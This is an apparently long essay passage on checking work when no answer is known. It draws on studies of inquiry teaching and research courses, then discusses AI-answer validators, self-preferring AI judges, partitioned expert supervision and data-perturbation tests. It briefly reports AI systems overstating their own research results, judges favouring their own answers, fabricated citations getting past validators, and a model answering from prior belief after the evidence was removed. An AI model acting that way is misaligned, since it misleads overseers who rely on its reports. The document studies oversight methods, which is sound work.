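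Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that good inquiry teaching is not minimally guided, since teachers and materials give students a great deal of help. Later meta-analyses mostly support a position between the two sides. Louis Alfieri and colleagues found in 2011 that students left to discover things unaided did 0.38 standard deviations worse than students who received explicit instruction. Students who had help with their discoveries did 0.30 standard deviations better than students taught in other ways. In 2012, Erin Furtak and colleagues pooled 37 studies of inquiry teaching in science and found that it had a positive effect on average. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations larger when teachers led the activities than when students did.

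The objection to inquiry therefore holds up well when novices are left alone, but not in general. On an open problem, a teacher who doesn't know the answer can still split the work into stages, keep a record of what the students have tried, and remind them to test an alternative. But the teacher can't give hints that reliably lead toward the solution, because that requires knowing it.

Ard Lazonder and Ruth Harmsen compared kinds of guidance in a 2016 meta-analysis of 72 studies. Guidance improved both what students learned and how well they did on the inquiry task. The kind of guidance affected how well they did on the task, but not what they learned. An overseer of AI cares mainly about the quality of the work, which seems to depend more than learning does on the kind of help given.

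### One research course, nine instructors

An instructor can change what students think the work is for, even when everyone follows the same curriculum. In *Not the same CURE*, Goodwin, Cary and Shortlidge (2022) studied 20 sections of an introductory biology course that nine graduate teaching assistants taught at one American university. In groups of three or four, students tried to isolate a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, from soil. Soil contains so many kinds of phage that biologists presume any phage a group isolates is new to science. Students enter theirs in a national database.

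None of the nine assistants specialized in these viruses or knew what their students would find. All of them attended the university's two-day training session and weekly meetings, and new assistants also practiced the laboratory techniques.

Goodwin and colleagues held discussions with 406 students while the assistants were out of the room. Students of six assistants made mostly positive comments, while students of the other three mostly described problems, such as poor explanations or an instructor who became frustrated when they did not understand. About half of one assistant's students thought collaboration was among their instructor's highest priorities, compared with about a tenth of the students of two others.

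The assistants also disagreed about whether the course involved real discovery. Five thought it did, while four thought the discoveries were too small or unlikely to matter to other scientists. Students were more skeptical. On average, only 14% of an assistant's students listed discovery among that assistant's top priorities.

On a survey about how much collaboration, repetition and discovery the course involved, most assistants gave ratings fairly close to their students', but three gave much higher ones. This is a reason for caution about the Biomind study, which relied heavily on interviews with teachers about their own teaching.

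Goodwin and colleagues measured what students perceived in one term at one university. They saw no connection with teaching experience, but with only nine assistants they could not tell which of an instructor's characteristics made the difference. The survey also fitted their data slightly less well than researchers usually consider acceptable.

The most worrying result for an overseer is that few students, whoever taught them, thought accurate data was one of their instructor's top priorities. Many thought learning to troubleshoot on their own was one of the lowest. The data were not necessarily poor, however. Goodwin and colleagues noticed no connection between who taught a group and whether it isolated a phage, so students who disliked their instructor's teaching were not obviously less successful in the laboratory.

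## Laboratory courses with expected and unknown results

Students in most laboratory courses have an expected result to aim for, unlike students who isolate a new phage. In *Confirming what we know*, Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018) studied what physics students do when the result they expect is wrong. They read the lab notes of 107 groups at two research universities and a community college.

In their first lab session, the groups tested whether a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, depends on how far they pull it back. Their instructions gave the textbook formula T = 2π√(ℓ/g), where ℓ is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula does not include the size of the swing, so it predicts the same period for every swing. But the formula is an approximation for small swings. A pendulum released at 40 degrees has a period about 3% longer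 than one released at 10 degrees, and careful students can measure this.

The students also learned a statistic for comparing two sets of measurements. A value below 1 means the sets are indistinguishable, a value above 3 means they differ, and anything in between is unclear. By the end of the session, 40 groups had measured a clear difference. The course aimed to have students draw conclusions from their data and keep improving their measurements, and it did not require any particular result.

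Even so, about 30% of the groups recorded at least one questionable research practice. The most common was an unjustified interpretation, which appeared in 20% of the notes. For example, one group decided that its experiment was inaccurate because the statistic was high. Three groups deliberately increased their uncertainty to make the difference disappear. One group multiplied its standard errors by ten because it "liked" the resulting low values of the statistic.

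Among the groups with questionable practices, 70% were trying to confirm the formula, and another 20% tried to confirm it at some point but less consistently. Groups that tried to confirm the formula got similar measurements to groups with no questionable practices, but were less likely to reject the formula when their own data contradicted it (p = 0.022). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that students' expectations had more effect on their conclusions than on their measurements.

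The rate of questionable practices also differed between two terms at the same institution, so the teaching probably matters, though it may only have changed how much students wrote down. Smith, Stein and Holmes followed up in 2020 with surveys, interviews and video. The overwhelming majority of students arrived believing that labs exist to confirm known results, and most of their earlier labs had done that. Questionable practices continued even when students were told that the course had a different purpose. The videos suggested that these practices were more common than the lab notes had indicated.

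That is a problem for anyone who judges an investigation by the investigator's own account, as the Biomind teachers partly did with their students' logs. A log can show which steps the students took, but they may leave out any that would make a reader doubt the result. AI systems have also overstated results when writing up their own research.

### When both of the available explanations are wrong

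The pendulum students had one formula to accept or reject, while the students in Phillips, Sundstrom and colleagues (2021), *Not engaging with problems in the lab*, had to choose between two models, neither of which fitted the data. They threw balls in the air and measured the acceleration. In the first model, gravity is the only force, and the acceleration is 9.8 m/s² throughout. The second adds air resistance, so the acceleration should be more than 9.8 on the way up and less on the way down. A beach ball's acceleration is less than 9.8 in both directions, because the surrounding air also pushes the ball upward, as water pushes up a float.

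Of the seven groups in the recorded session, four noticed the problem and tried to work it out by checking their calculations, proposing new experiments or looking for another force. The other three did not engage with it and treated the lab either as a way to confirm a known result or as a series of requirements to get through quickly. The groups' interactions with the teaching assistant did not explain the difference.

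Seven groups in one class are too few to show how common this is. But the situation resembles a debate over an open problem in which both AI systems defend wrong answers. A judge who assumes that one of the two answers is right may never look for a third answer.

### When an expectation leads to useful checks

Expecting a particular result can also help. In *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab*, Descamps, Jeon and colleagues (2024) describe three students, called Holly, Judy and Peter, doing a version of the pendulum experiment. The students ran five trials at each of four angles, timing five swings per trial. Their average period was 0.042 seconds longer at 40 degrees than at 10 degrees. The true difference for a pendulum with a period of about 1.3 seconds is just under 0.04 seconds, so their measurement was quite good.

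Peter and Holly thought they had made a mistake. They asked whether friction, the way they released the weight, and timing errors could each have a larger effect at larger angles. Judy thought the pattern was too strong to ignore. When she plotted the data and got a perfectly straight line, Holly exclaimed that they had disproved Galileo's claim that the period stays the same. Peter then noticed that the graph wasn't showing their measurements, probably because of a spreadsheet error.

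Descamps and colleagues argue that the students' expectation made them take the discrepancy seriously and look for physical causes. But when they found nothing conclusive, Peter zoomed out on the graph until the line looked flat. The group planned to show both versions of the graph and explain that the line was "actually fairly horizontal".

They would have done better to time more swings. They estimated that their timing was accurate to 0.2 seconds over five swings, or 0.04 seconds per swing, which is about as large as the effect. Timing 20 swings would have reduced the uncertainty to 0.01 seconds per swing. They could have done this without knowing the answer, and it would have been equally useful whether Galileo was right or wrong.

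Peter's checks were reasonable, but he made them because the result was unwelcome. If the spreadsheet error had produced a flat line, he would have had less reason to look for it. When people check only surprising results, they miss mistakes that produce the expected result, so their conclusions lean toward what they expected even if every check is sound. An overseer can reduce this bias by choosing in advance what to check, or by checking some results at random.

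Telling students to look for flaws in the model instead is only a partial remedy. Descamps and colleagues mention a teaching assistant who tried this with mostly good results, but a student who wants to disprove a model also has a preferred answer. Three of the groups in the 2018 study were aiming to disprove the model.

### Measuring solar flares

In 2020 the pandemic forced the University of Colorado Boulder to move its introductory physics lab online. The university replaced the usual experiments with a research course on why the Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, is far hotter than its surface. More than 1,400 students took part over three semesters. Mason, Werth and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Coronal Heating as Determined by the Solar Flare Frequency Distribution*, with 964 of the students as co-authors.

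Physicists have two main explanations for the heat. One is that it comes from nanoflares, which are solar flares too small to observe individually. The other is that it comes from Alfvén waves, which travel along magnetic fields. Nobody can directly observe either of them heating the corona, but larger flares offer a clue. Small flares are more common than large ones, in a pattern that physicists describe with the formula

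dn/dE = A E^(−α)

Here n is the number of flares, E is the energy of a flare, A is a constant and α, the slope, describes how quickly flares become rarer as their energy increases. What matters is whether α is above or below 2:

- **α = 2:** Flares with a tenth of the energy are ten times as common, so small and large flares contribute equally to the total.
- **α = 2.16:** Flares with a tenth of the energy are about 14 times as common. The smaller the flares, the more energy they release together, so nanoflares could heat the corona.
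- **α = 1.63:** Flares with a tenth of the energy are only about four times as common and together release less than half as much energy. Nanoflares would then contribute too little.

This reasoning assumes that the pattern continues down to flares that nobody can see.

To find α, researchers need the energies of many flares. A satellite records the Sun's X-ray brightness every minute, but someone has to decide how much of that brightness belongs to a flare. Other flares may overlap with it, and the background may be rising or falling. Computer programs can do this with fixed rules, but they discard many flares that do not fit. In one recent example, only 17% of flares were left.

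The students did this work in teams of three or four:

1. Each team chose a flare. Some teams had instructions to pick a large or small one so that the sample covered every size.
2. The team estimated the background brightness just before the flare and subtracted it.
3. It decided when the flare began and ended, and added up the brightness in between.
4. It converted the total into energy.
5. Other students reviewed the analysis without knowing whose it was, and the team did not know who the reviewers were. The team then made corrections.

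The reviewers looked for clear mistakes, such as a wrong unit conversion or an error in the code, and judged whether the team's choices were reasonable. Nobody had a correct value to compare the energy with, but the reviewers could see whether a different reasonable choice would change it much. A large change was a good reason to look more closely.

The teams submitted 607 entries. Many teams had chosen the same flares, and the senior researchers removed the duplicates, leaving 350. They also checked each reported peak brightness against the satellite data and removed flares that overlapped with others or had an unsteady background. This left 212.

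Mason and colleagues note that the students' method kept 212 of 607 entries, or 35%, which compares favorably with the 17% that the computer program kept. This comparison understates how many flares the students' method could handle, because 257 of the lost entries were duplicates. Of the 350 different flares, 61% passed. These percentages don't measure accuracy, though, because a method that keeps more flares may simply be less strict.

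The senior researchers calculated a slope of 1.63 ± 0.03 from the 212 flares. They concluded that Alfvén waves, rather than nanoflares, are the dominant source of heat, though they thought both were probably important.

### What each check could catch

The course had no answer key for the slope or for the energy of any flare, but it had several layers of checking. They covered different mistakes:

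| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous review by other students | Wrong units, coding errors, choices that strongly affected the energy | A mistake in the method that all the teams had learned |
| Comparing three or more analyses of the same flare | One team's unusual result | An error that most of those teams made |
| Review by senior researchers | Wrong peak brightness, overlapping flares, unsteady backgrounds | A wrong assumption of their own |
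| Measurements from another satellite | Wrong calibration of the main instrument | Badly chosen start and end times |

When several teams analyzed the same flare separately, the spread of their answers could have shown how much the results depended on judgment. But Mason and colleagues kept only one result for each flare and do not report how far the teams disagreed. If more than two teams had analyzed a flare, they kept the result closest to the average, and if exactly two had, they picked one at random.

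The other satellite carried MinXSS-1, an instrument that engineers had calibrated against a known standard before launch. It had observed three of the students' flares, and its energy measurements differed from theirs by −18%, +29% and −15% of the smaller value in each pair. Mason and colleagues concluded from this that the students' energies were reasonably accurate.

Comparing the two energies tested the main instrument more than the students' work, because the researchers used the students' background periods and start and end times to guide their analysis of the MinXSS-1 data. If a team had ended its flare too early, both energies would have been too low and would still have agreed.

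Calibration also matters less for the slope, α, than for the energies. If the main instrument overstated every flare's energy by 20%, α would not change, because it depends only on the relative numbers of flares of different sizes. A percentage error that varied with flare size would change α, but three flares are too few to detect such an error reliably.

A mistake in the final calculation would be more serious. Some teams had chosen rare, large flares, so the 212 flares did not show how often each size occurs. To correct for this, the senior researchers used the satellite's full list of 18,833 flares to measure how quickly flares become rarer as their peak brightness increases. They then combined that measurement with the relationship between brightness and energy, which they derived from the students' results.

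For peak brightness alone, the slope was 2.16, above the threshold, so the conclusion depends on the conversion from brightness to energy. But in the students' data the two were almost proportional, with an exponent of 0.97. Almost proportional quantities should have almost the same slope, and combining the two published exponents directly gives a slope between 2.1 and 2.2, not 1.63.

The researchers' final fit also accounted for the uncertainty in both steps, which might explain some of the gap. Mason and colleagues do not discuss the gap, though, and they describe no separate check of the fit. They have published their code, so other researchers can look for the reason. The students' reviews could not have settled the question, because the slope could be wrong even if every flare's energy were right.

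The ±0.03 also covers only the uncertainty in fitting a line to the data, not the uncertainty from the choice of method. Mason and colleagues compare their result with four earlier studies of the Sun. The two that calculated energies found slopes between 1.5 and 1.6, while the two that used peak brightness found 1.98 and 2.11. Agreement with the other energy studies is some support for 1.63, but the choice of method seems to change the slope by about 0.5, many times the stated uncertainty.

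The course did have one advantage over the pendulum lab. A team working on a single flare had no expected energy to aim for, and its flare would barely affect the final slope, so the team could do little to bias the result. Dividing the work this way could also help in overseeing AI, since a system that doesn't know which conclusion its part will support has less to aim for. Whoever combines the parts still knows which conclusion they support, so that step needs its own check.

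### Does it matter to students that the result is new?

Students seem to have benefited from the solar-flare course whether or not its conclusion is right. In *Enhancing students' views of experimental physics through a course-based undergraduate research experience*, Werth, West and colleagues (2023) compared these students' survey answers with those of more than 20,000 students in 363 other first-year physics labs. The survey measures how closely students' views of experimental physics match those of experts, based on how far they agree with a set of statements.

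Werth and colleagues adjusted for students' earlier answers, majors and gender, and found that the solar-flare students had more expert-like views on many of the statements, including those about communicating results and about confidence in their ability to do research. Their views were not significantly less expert-like on any statement. But the course differed from an ordinary lab in many ways, including its emphasis on teamwork and coding, so the comparison cannot show that the unknown result caused the difference.

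In 2018, Cissy Ballen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of discovery. They taught three versions of a biology lab to 412 students who were not majoring in biology:

- **Full research course:** Students asked questions that nobody had answered in the literature, using data from a research program on campus, and emailed their final presentations to a researcher there.
- **Discovery only:** Students investigated new questions but did not send their results to anyone.
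- **Ordinary inquiry:** Students carried out an investigation with neither new questions nor an outside audience.

Discovery had no significant effect on students' grades, confidence or sense of ownership over the work. This would be important if it held up, because research courses are much harder to run than ordinary labs.

However, Ballen and colleagues assigned whole lecture sections to each version rather than individual students. Students in a section share a lecturer and a timetable, and may have chosen the section for similar reasons. The experiment therefore provides much less information than 412 separate random assignments would, and a difference between sections could hide an effect of discovery or make one appear where there is none.

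It is also unclear how different the versions were. Students in all three rated their course similarly for discovery and relevance. Critics doubted that the five sessions of research were enough time for a real discovery, or that one email made the work relevant to a wider community. Goodwin and colleagues found that students in a phage course often did not see discovery as a priority either, so an instructor may have to do more than choose a question with no known answer.

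The outcome measures were weak too. Ballen and colleagues drew conclusions about the feeling of ownership from single survey questions, although it is hard to capture with one question. They also gave no clear reason to expect discovery to raise grades.

In another study, science majors who had opportunities to make relevant discoveries were more likely to feel that the project was theirs. But opportunities to repeat experiments and fix problems may have had more influence than discovery. If so, an ordinary lab could provide some of the same benefit by giving students time to try again.

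### What research courses improve

Larger studies have found some benefits, but no clear difference on many outcomes. DeChenne-Peters, Rakus and colleagues (2023), in *Length of course-based undergraduate research experiences (CURE) impacts student learning*, studied the network of malate dehydrogenase courses that Provost belongs to. Across 19 institutions, they compared 326 students in full-term research courses with 549 who did a research project for part of the term and 603 in ordinary labs.

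One test asked students to describe how they would design an experiment. Instructors from other institutions scored the answers against a list of ten elements. After adjusting for scores at the start of term, students in full-term research courses did better than those in ordinary labs. They were also more interested in scientific careers and more likely to plan further research. The three groups did not differ significantly on a 28-question test of scientific literacy, which covers skills such as evaluating methods and interpreting data, or in their own ratings of how much they had learned.

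Pairs of instructors who scored the same experimental design often disagreed, with a correlation of about 0.7 between their scores, and DeChenne-Peters and colleagues had to drop three raters who agreed too little with the others. These instructors were using a scoring guide to mark a standard exercise. Judging the design of an experiment on an open problem is probably harder.

In *Faculty curriculum development to open the gates to STEM* (October 2026), Haeger, Amoah and Nimfour reported much larger differences at the University of Arizona. Among first-year students who took a research course, 91.4% were still in a science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) major at the university a year later, compared with 67.5% of students who did not take one.

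Much of this gap could come from differences between the students. Those in research courses had a first-semester grade average of 3.36, against 2.70 for the others, and were twice as likely to have started in a STEM major. Haeger and colleagues therefore matched the 232 students in research courses with similar students who had not taken a research course. The research-course students still had significantly higher retention. The course listings did not say which sections involved research, so students probably did not choose a section for its research.

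Some differences remained after matching. Of the students in research courses, 80% had started in a STEM major, compared with 48% of the matched group. Students who took a research course in the spring had already stayed through their first semester, which biased the retention comparison in their favor. Haeger and colleagues excluded students who took a research course in their second year for a similar reason.

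Some studies of research courses are less encouraging. One, with more than 2,500 students, found that an introductory biology research course had benefits only when students chose to enroll. When the course was compulsory, it did not improve retention or lead more students to take further biology courses. Another study found that a research course had minimal effects on grades and confidence and did not improve retention after a year.

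Random assignment would settle much of this, but it is rare. According to *A CURE on the Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, no study of an opt-in research course had randomly assigned volunteers to either that course or an ordinary one.

### A course on solar cells

The University of Colorado has since built a research course that students take in person. *Design and Initial Evaluation of a Photovoltaics-focused Course-based Undergraduate Research Experience* (Merritt and Lewandowski, 2026) describes how second-year physics students test perovskite solar cells, which are easier to make than silicon cells but wear out sooner. Researchers do not fully understand why. A scientist at a national laboratory supplies the cells and guides the research, because the laboratory has more combinations of conditions to test than it can handle alone.

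Students begin by measuring a new cell. Each team then keeps its cell at one of four temperatures, from 55 to 70 °C, under light of one of four wavelengths. Every week they measure how much current the cell produces and how efficiently it turns light into electricity. The first measurements are a useful baseline because heat can't explain poor performance that began before the cell was heated.

Students measure six to eight small areas of each cell separately, so they can spot a faulty reading. But the areas share one cell and spend the term under the same lamp, so a manufacturing defect or an overly bright lamp may give the same misleading result in every area. Measuring a different cell at another station would be a better test.

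Partway through the term, the teams choose their own questions and answer them with the whole class's data. Merritt and Lewandowski planned it this way because students new to research find it hard to write a good question before they have seen any data. But a team may choose a question because of a chance pattern. If 20 teams each test a relationship that does not exist, at the usual 5% threshold, on average one of them will find a significant result. A later class could test such a finding on new cells, which the solar-flare course could not do after it ended.

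The course also allows students to use AI to write and debug code. They must review the code and state which tools they used, how and when. The statement gives instructors a record, but the review may not catch many errors, because before the course 24% of students had never written any code and 38% did not feel confident with it. These students are not expert judges of the AI's work, and a program that runs without errors can still calculate the wrong efficiency. Students could test the code on a few measurements they have already worked out by hand, even though nobody knows what the full analysis should show.

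Merritt and Lewandowski evaluated the first term mainly through students' written reflections, which most often mentioned collaboration, the relevance of the work and scientific practices. Students associated real research with uncertainty and setbacks, although fewer described themselves as researchers. These reflections show how students experienced the course, but not how accurate their measurements were or how often they caught mistakes in AI-written code.

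## Screening AI answers to unsolved questions

Students in the solar-flare course reviewed one another's results, but AI systems can answer hard questions much faster than people can review the answers, so researchers have tried to automate the first round of checking. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They released the collection in August 2025.

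They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Simple rules left 33,916. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes to suggest that people cared about it.
2. An AI filter left 7,685. GPT-4o attempted each question. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. It also had to put the chance that GPT-4o was right at 40% or less, and the chance that an expert could solve the question at 70% or less.
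3. People picked the final 500, mostly by votes on the larger sites.

Two mathematics sites supplied 308 of the questions. One of these questions is whether the plane can be colored in two colors so that every disk of a given size is half one color and half the other. On other sites, people asked when the first overland road from Sweden to Finland opened, or for the title of a science fiction story they half remembered. Not all of these are open problems. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a question may go unanswered because it is hard or because nobody who could answer it saw it.

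### How the validators work

The validators combine three checks, all carried out by AI models:

- **Reconstructing the question:** The model works out what question the answer would fit and compares it with the real one. This is meant to catch an answer that has drifted onto a different topic.
- **Facts and logic:** The model looks for false statements, arithmetic mistakes and bad reasoning.
- **Correctness:** The model judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

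In the main validator, OpenAI's o3 applies the checks in this order. At each stage it gives a verdict and then rechecks it twice. The answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favorable, so it needs nine favorable verdicts to pass all three stages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer about the road to Finland described a route around the north of the Gulf of Bothnia that developed gradually during the 17th and 18th centuries. The answer passed the first two stages because it fitted the question and contained no obvious error, but it failed the third because it gave no firm date and no sources.

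### Why the validators needed other questions

Nie and colleagues tried more than 40 ways of combining models, checks and votes. Unsolved questions have no known answers, so the researchers compared these methods on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions written by specialists, and withheld the answer key from the validators. Five AI models each answered 100 of the questions, and 65 of the 500 answers were correct.

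| Validator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 13.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple prompt | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3 with all three stages | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with all three stages, both accepting | 40.0% | 24.6% |

Asking Claude whether an answer was right was barely better than accepting every answer. The strictest combination did best, though it rejected three quarters of the correct answers. A debate among three models reached a precision of only 24.7%. Extra strictness did not always help, since o3's precision and recall both fell when it had to give five favorable verdicts at each stage instead of three.

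The 40% figure is uncertain because it comes from just 40 accepted answers, 16 of them correct. The plausible range is about 26% to 55%. The figure is also the best of more than 40 results on the same answers, so part of its lead is probably luck.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a validator screens answers. Nie and colleagues motivate their approach with the finding that models are better at judging answers to hard questions than at producing them. o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly and was right about 65% of the time when judging other models' answers, though a coin toss would be right half the time. On the 500 answers in the table, a validator that rejected everything would have been 87% accurate, more than any validator they tried.

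The validators also showed a similar pattern of accuracy on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers. This is some evidence that the results apply to Stack Exchange questions. But all 30 had been solved, so they may differ from unsolved ones.

### When correct answers are rare

Even 40% precision would be too much to expect on harder questions. Suppose only 10 of the 500 answers had been correct instead of 65, and the best validator had still accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers:

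| | 65 correct answers | 10 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 16 of 65 | about 2.5 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 of 435 | about 27 of 490 |
| Precision | 40% | about 8% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how well the validator works on UQ. In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are correct, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of wrong answers accepted, then

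precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *r* is about 4.5 times *f*, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 4.5. That helps much less when the odds start at 1 to 49. To reach 90% precision with 10 correct answers and the same recall, the validator could accept only about one in 1,800 wrong answers, but it accepted one in 18.

The published results suggest that the real rates changed between the two sets of questions. On the substitute questions, o3's three-stage validator accepted about 11% of wrong answers. On the unsolved questions, it accepted 5% of all answers from the four models that appeared in both tests. Unless more than half of those answers were right, which is very unlikely, it must have accepted a smaller share of wrong answers than it did on the substitute questions. It may have accepted a smaller share of correct answers too, but nobody has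 measured that.

### What people found among the accepted answers

For the unsolved questions, Nie and colleagues used o3's three-stage validator rather than the stricter combination with Gemini. At least one model's answer passed on 144 of the 500 questions. By September 22, 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for 10, six of them in mathematics.

AI answers solved 11% of the 91 questions checked, but it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so questions with only wrong answers are overrepresented among those checked. The share of all 144 questions solved could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the 53 unchecked questions has a correct answer, to 44%, if all of them do.

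The people checking had no answer key either, and some of their verdicts are debatable:

- **A planet near a black hole.** Someone asked how to estimate the temperature of a planet in the film *Interstellar*. The model o4-mini gave a method but did not work through the whole calculation. The person who had asked said they would accept it, so it counts as correct.
- **The forgotten story.** Another person described a man who wakes to find that society has collapsed. The model o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's *The Year of the Quiet Sun* but made up some publication details, and a reviewer marked the answer incorrect. Someone on Stack Exchange later gave the same title, citing the AI's answer, and the person who had asked accepted it.
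- **A question in mathematical logic.** o3-pro cited a 1994 paper that does not exist. The reviewer marked the answer incorrect for this reason and did not say whether the mathematics was right.

Invented references were a common failure. The validator missed them because its models relied on their own reasoning instead of searching the web. This seems fairly easy to fix. A program can look up a reference even when nobody knows the answer to the question, although finding it would not show that the argument is correct.

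Some answers passed by stating that the question was open. When someone asked for a faster way to find the signs of a graph's eigenvalues, o4-mini explained at length that it knew of none. A reviewer called this a long-winded way of saying "I don't know". The answer might be accurate, but the third check was supposed to establish that an answer solves the problem, and this one does not.

Nie and colleagues also compared the validator's verdicts with people's on 25 unsolved questions. The validator and the people agreed on 92% to 100% of answers, depending on which model wrote them. But almost all the answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have matched people's verdicts at least 96% of the time. The validator accepted three answers, and people accepted one of those.

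### Judges that favor their own answers

On questions with known answers, Nie and colleagues found that simple validators overrated some models' answers. Gemini greatly overrated its own answers compared with other models'. OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage validator removed most of this bias.

A validator's mistakes can put models in the wrong order. Nie and colleagues used six validators to rank five answering models, and four of the models came first under at least one validator. Only the strongest validator matched the true ranking. Without an answer key, they would not have known which ranking to believe, so UQ ranks models by the number of answers that people have verified.

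Progress therefore depends on how much checking people do. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* listed nine models but still only 10 solved questions. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model, but none of its answers counted as verified. They were not necessarily all wrong, since some may not have been checked. UQ's page for another model, *DeepSeek R1*, showed at least one answer from August 2025 still waiting for a person to check it.

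A newer benchmark, *OpenProblemBench*, relies on AI judges instead. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 82 unresolved problems from research papers, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. They favored problems where a judge could check the decisive steps, such as whether a proposed counterexample meets the stated conditions. Seven AI systems had up to 12 hours for each problem. Four AI models then judged each solution separately and were told not to fill in missing steps.

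GPT-6 Astra did best under every judge, with 9 to 15 problems judged solved and an average of 14.0%. The order of the other systems depended on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that it had solved seven problems and Qwen3.8-Max two, while Qwen3.8-Max judged that it had solved six and GPT-5.6 Sol five. Each ranked itself above the other, which looks like the self-preference in UQ, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right to accept fewer of Qwen3.8-Max's answers.

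Li, Hu and colleagues caution that their judges may make the same mistakes as each other, so how often they agree is not a measure of how often they are wrong. Specialists could check the few solutions that the judges accepted. For some of the mathematics questions, proofs that a computer can check would avoid the problem.

### Testing a solution on related problems

Another approach is to test whether a solution helps with closely related problems, since a correct solution should contain a method that works on them too. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model a research-level mathematics problem with a proposed solution, then asked it to solve related problems with known answers. The solution's score was the model's average accuracy on those problems.

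In one example, the original problem was to add up certain coefficients for a symmetry group called D8, and a related problem was to find the same sum for another group, E7. One solution confused two quantities and got the wrong sum for D8. The same confusion would probably mislead anyone who used that solution to work on the E7 problem.

With gpt-oss-120B, this method ranked a correct solution first on 76% of the problems, compared with 67% when the same model judged the solutions directly. The new method was also less easily influenced by a confident style or appeals to authority.

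The related problems were unusually good, though, because mathematicians who had already solved the original problem wrote them to be straightforward for anyone who understood its solution. Nobody could do this as reliably for an open problem. About half of the proposed solutions were also correct, so there was always a correct one to find. A ranking still puts one solution first even if all of them are wrong.

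### Experts who can only rule answers out

A specialist who does not know the answer to a question that spans several fields may still be able to rule out one option. A cardiologist, for example, might be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

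Suppose each question has *K* options and each option has its own specialist. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the answer. A "yes" reveals the answer, while a "no" rules out one of the wrong options, each with equal probability.

Now let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *q* the share of "no" questions on which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. If the AI is right, it always avoids that option. If it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, so it avoids the one ruled out with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Therefore

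*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1) = (*A* + *K* − 2)/(*K* − 1)

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

The estimate is correct on average, but each "no" carries less information than a known answer. If a question has *K* options and the AI is right a fraction *A* of the time, researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* such judgments to match the precision of one known answer. With four options, that is about four judgments when the AI is right 70% of the time, but 21 when it is right 10% of the time. The method therefore needs the most judgments on the questions that AI systems usually get wrong.

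The specialists' judgments replace the answer key, so they have to be reliable. With four options, an error of one percentage point in *q* becomes an error of three points in *A*. The specialists must also cover every option. If the AI's mistakes are mostly in a field with no specialist, the random choice no longer works, and the AI will look better than it is.

Open problems also raise two larger difficulties for the method. It needs a list of options that includes the right answer, and an open problem rarely comes with such a list. It also estimates how often an AI is right across many questions, which doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right. If a specialist rules out the AI's answer, the overseer knows to reject it, but an answer the specialist can't rule out may still be wrong.

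### Changing the data to see whether the answer follows

When an AI analyzes a dataset, an overseer can change the data and see whether the conclusion changes too. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this in October 2026 with questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. They made three kinds of altered dataset:

- **Same evidence:** They shuffled the order of cells and genes, so the answer should stay the same.
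- **No evidence:** They deleted the gene in question, for instance, so the AI should change its answer or report that the data cannot settle the question.
- **Reversed evidence:** They moved a gene's activity to a different type of cell, for instance, so the answer should change to that type.

In one run, they deleted the gene PECAM1 and asked the AI which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The original benchmark gave this answer full marks.

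The Claude-based systems answered 95% of the 18 questions correctly with the original data, and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the system also responded properly when the evidence was removed and when it was reversed. By this measure, the systems scored 41%.

Prior knowledge seems to be part of the reason. On ten questions about genes, hiding the genes' names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The systems behaved somewhat like the physics students who trusted the pendulum formula over their own measurements. An AI cannot remember the answer to an open problem, but it may well expect a particular answer.

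For each question, a statistic chosen in advance replaces the answer key. If the question is which type of cell uses a gene most, the statistic is the gene's average activity in each type. This works only for questions that a simple statistic can settle, which were 22 of the benchmark's 193. For four of those, the original data did not support the benchmark's answer, so Zhang and Li left them out.

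For some problems, an overseer does not need the statistic. Suppose an AI estimates that a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points compared with a placebo. If the overseer secretly swaps the labels of the two groups, the same analysis should find that the "drug" raises it by 3 points. The overseer can check whether the answer changes sign without knowing the drug's true effect. Zhang and Li used this kind of test on synthetic genetics problems, comparing each system's new answer with its earlier one.

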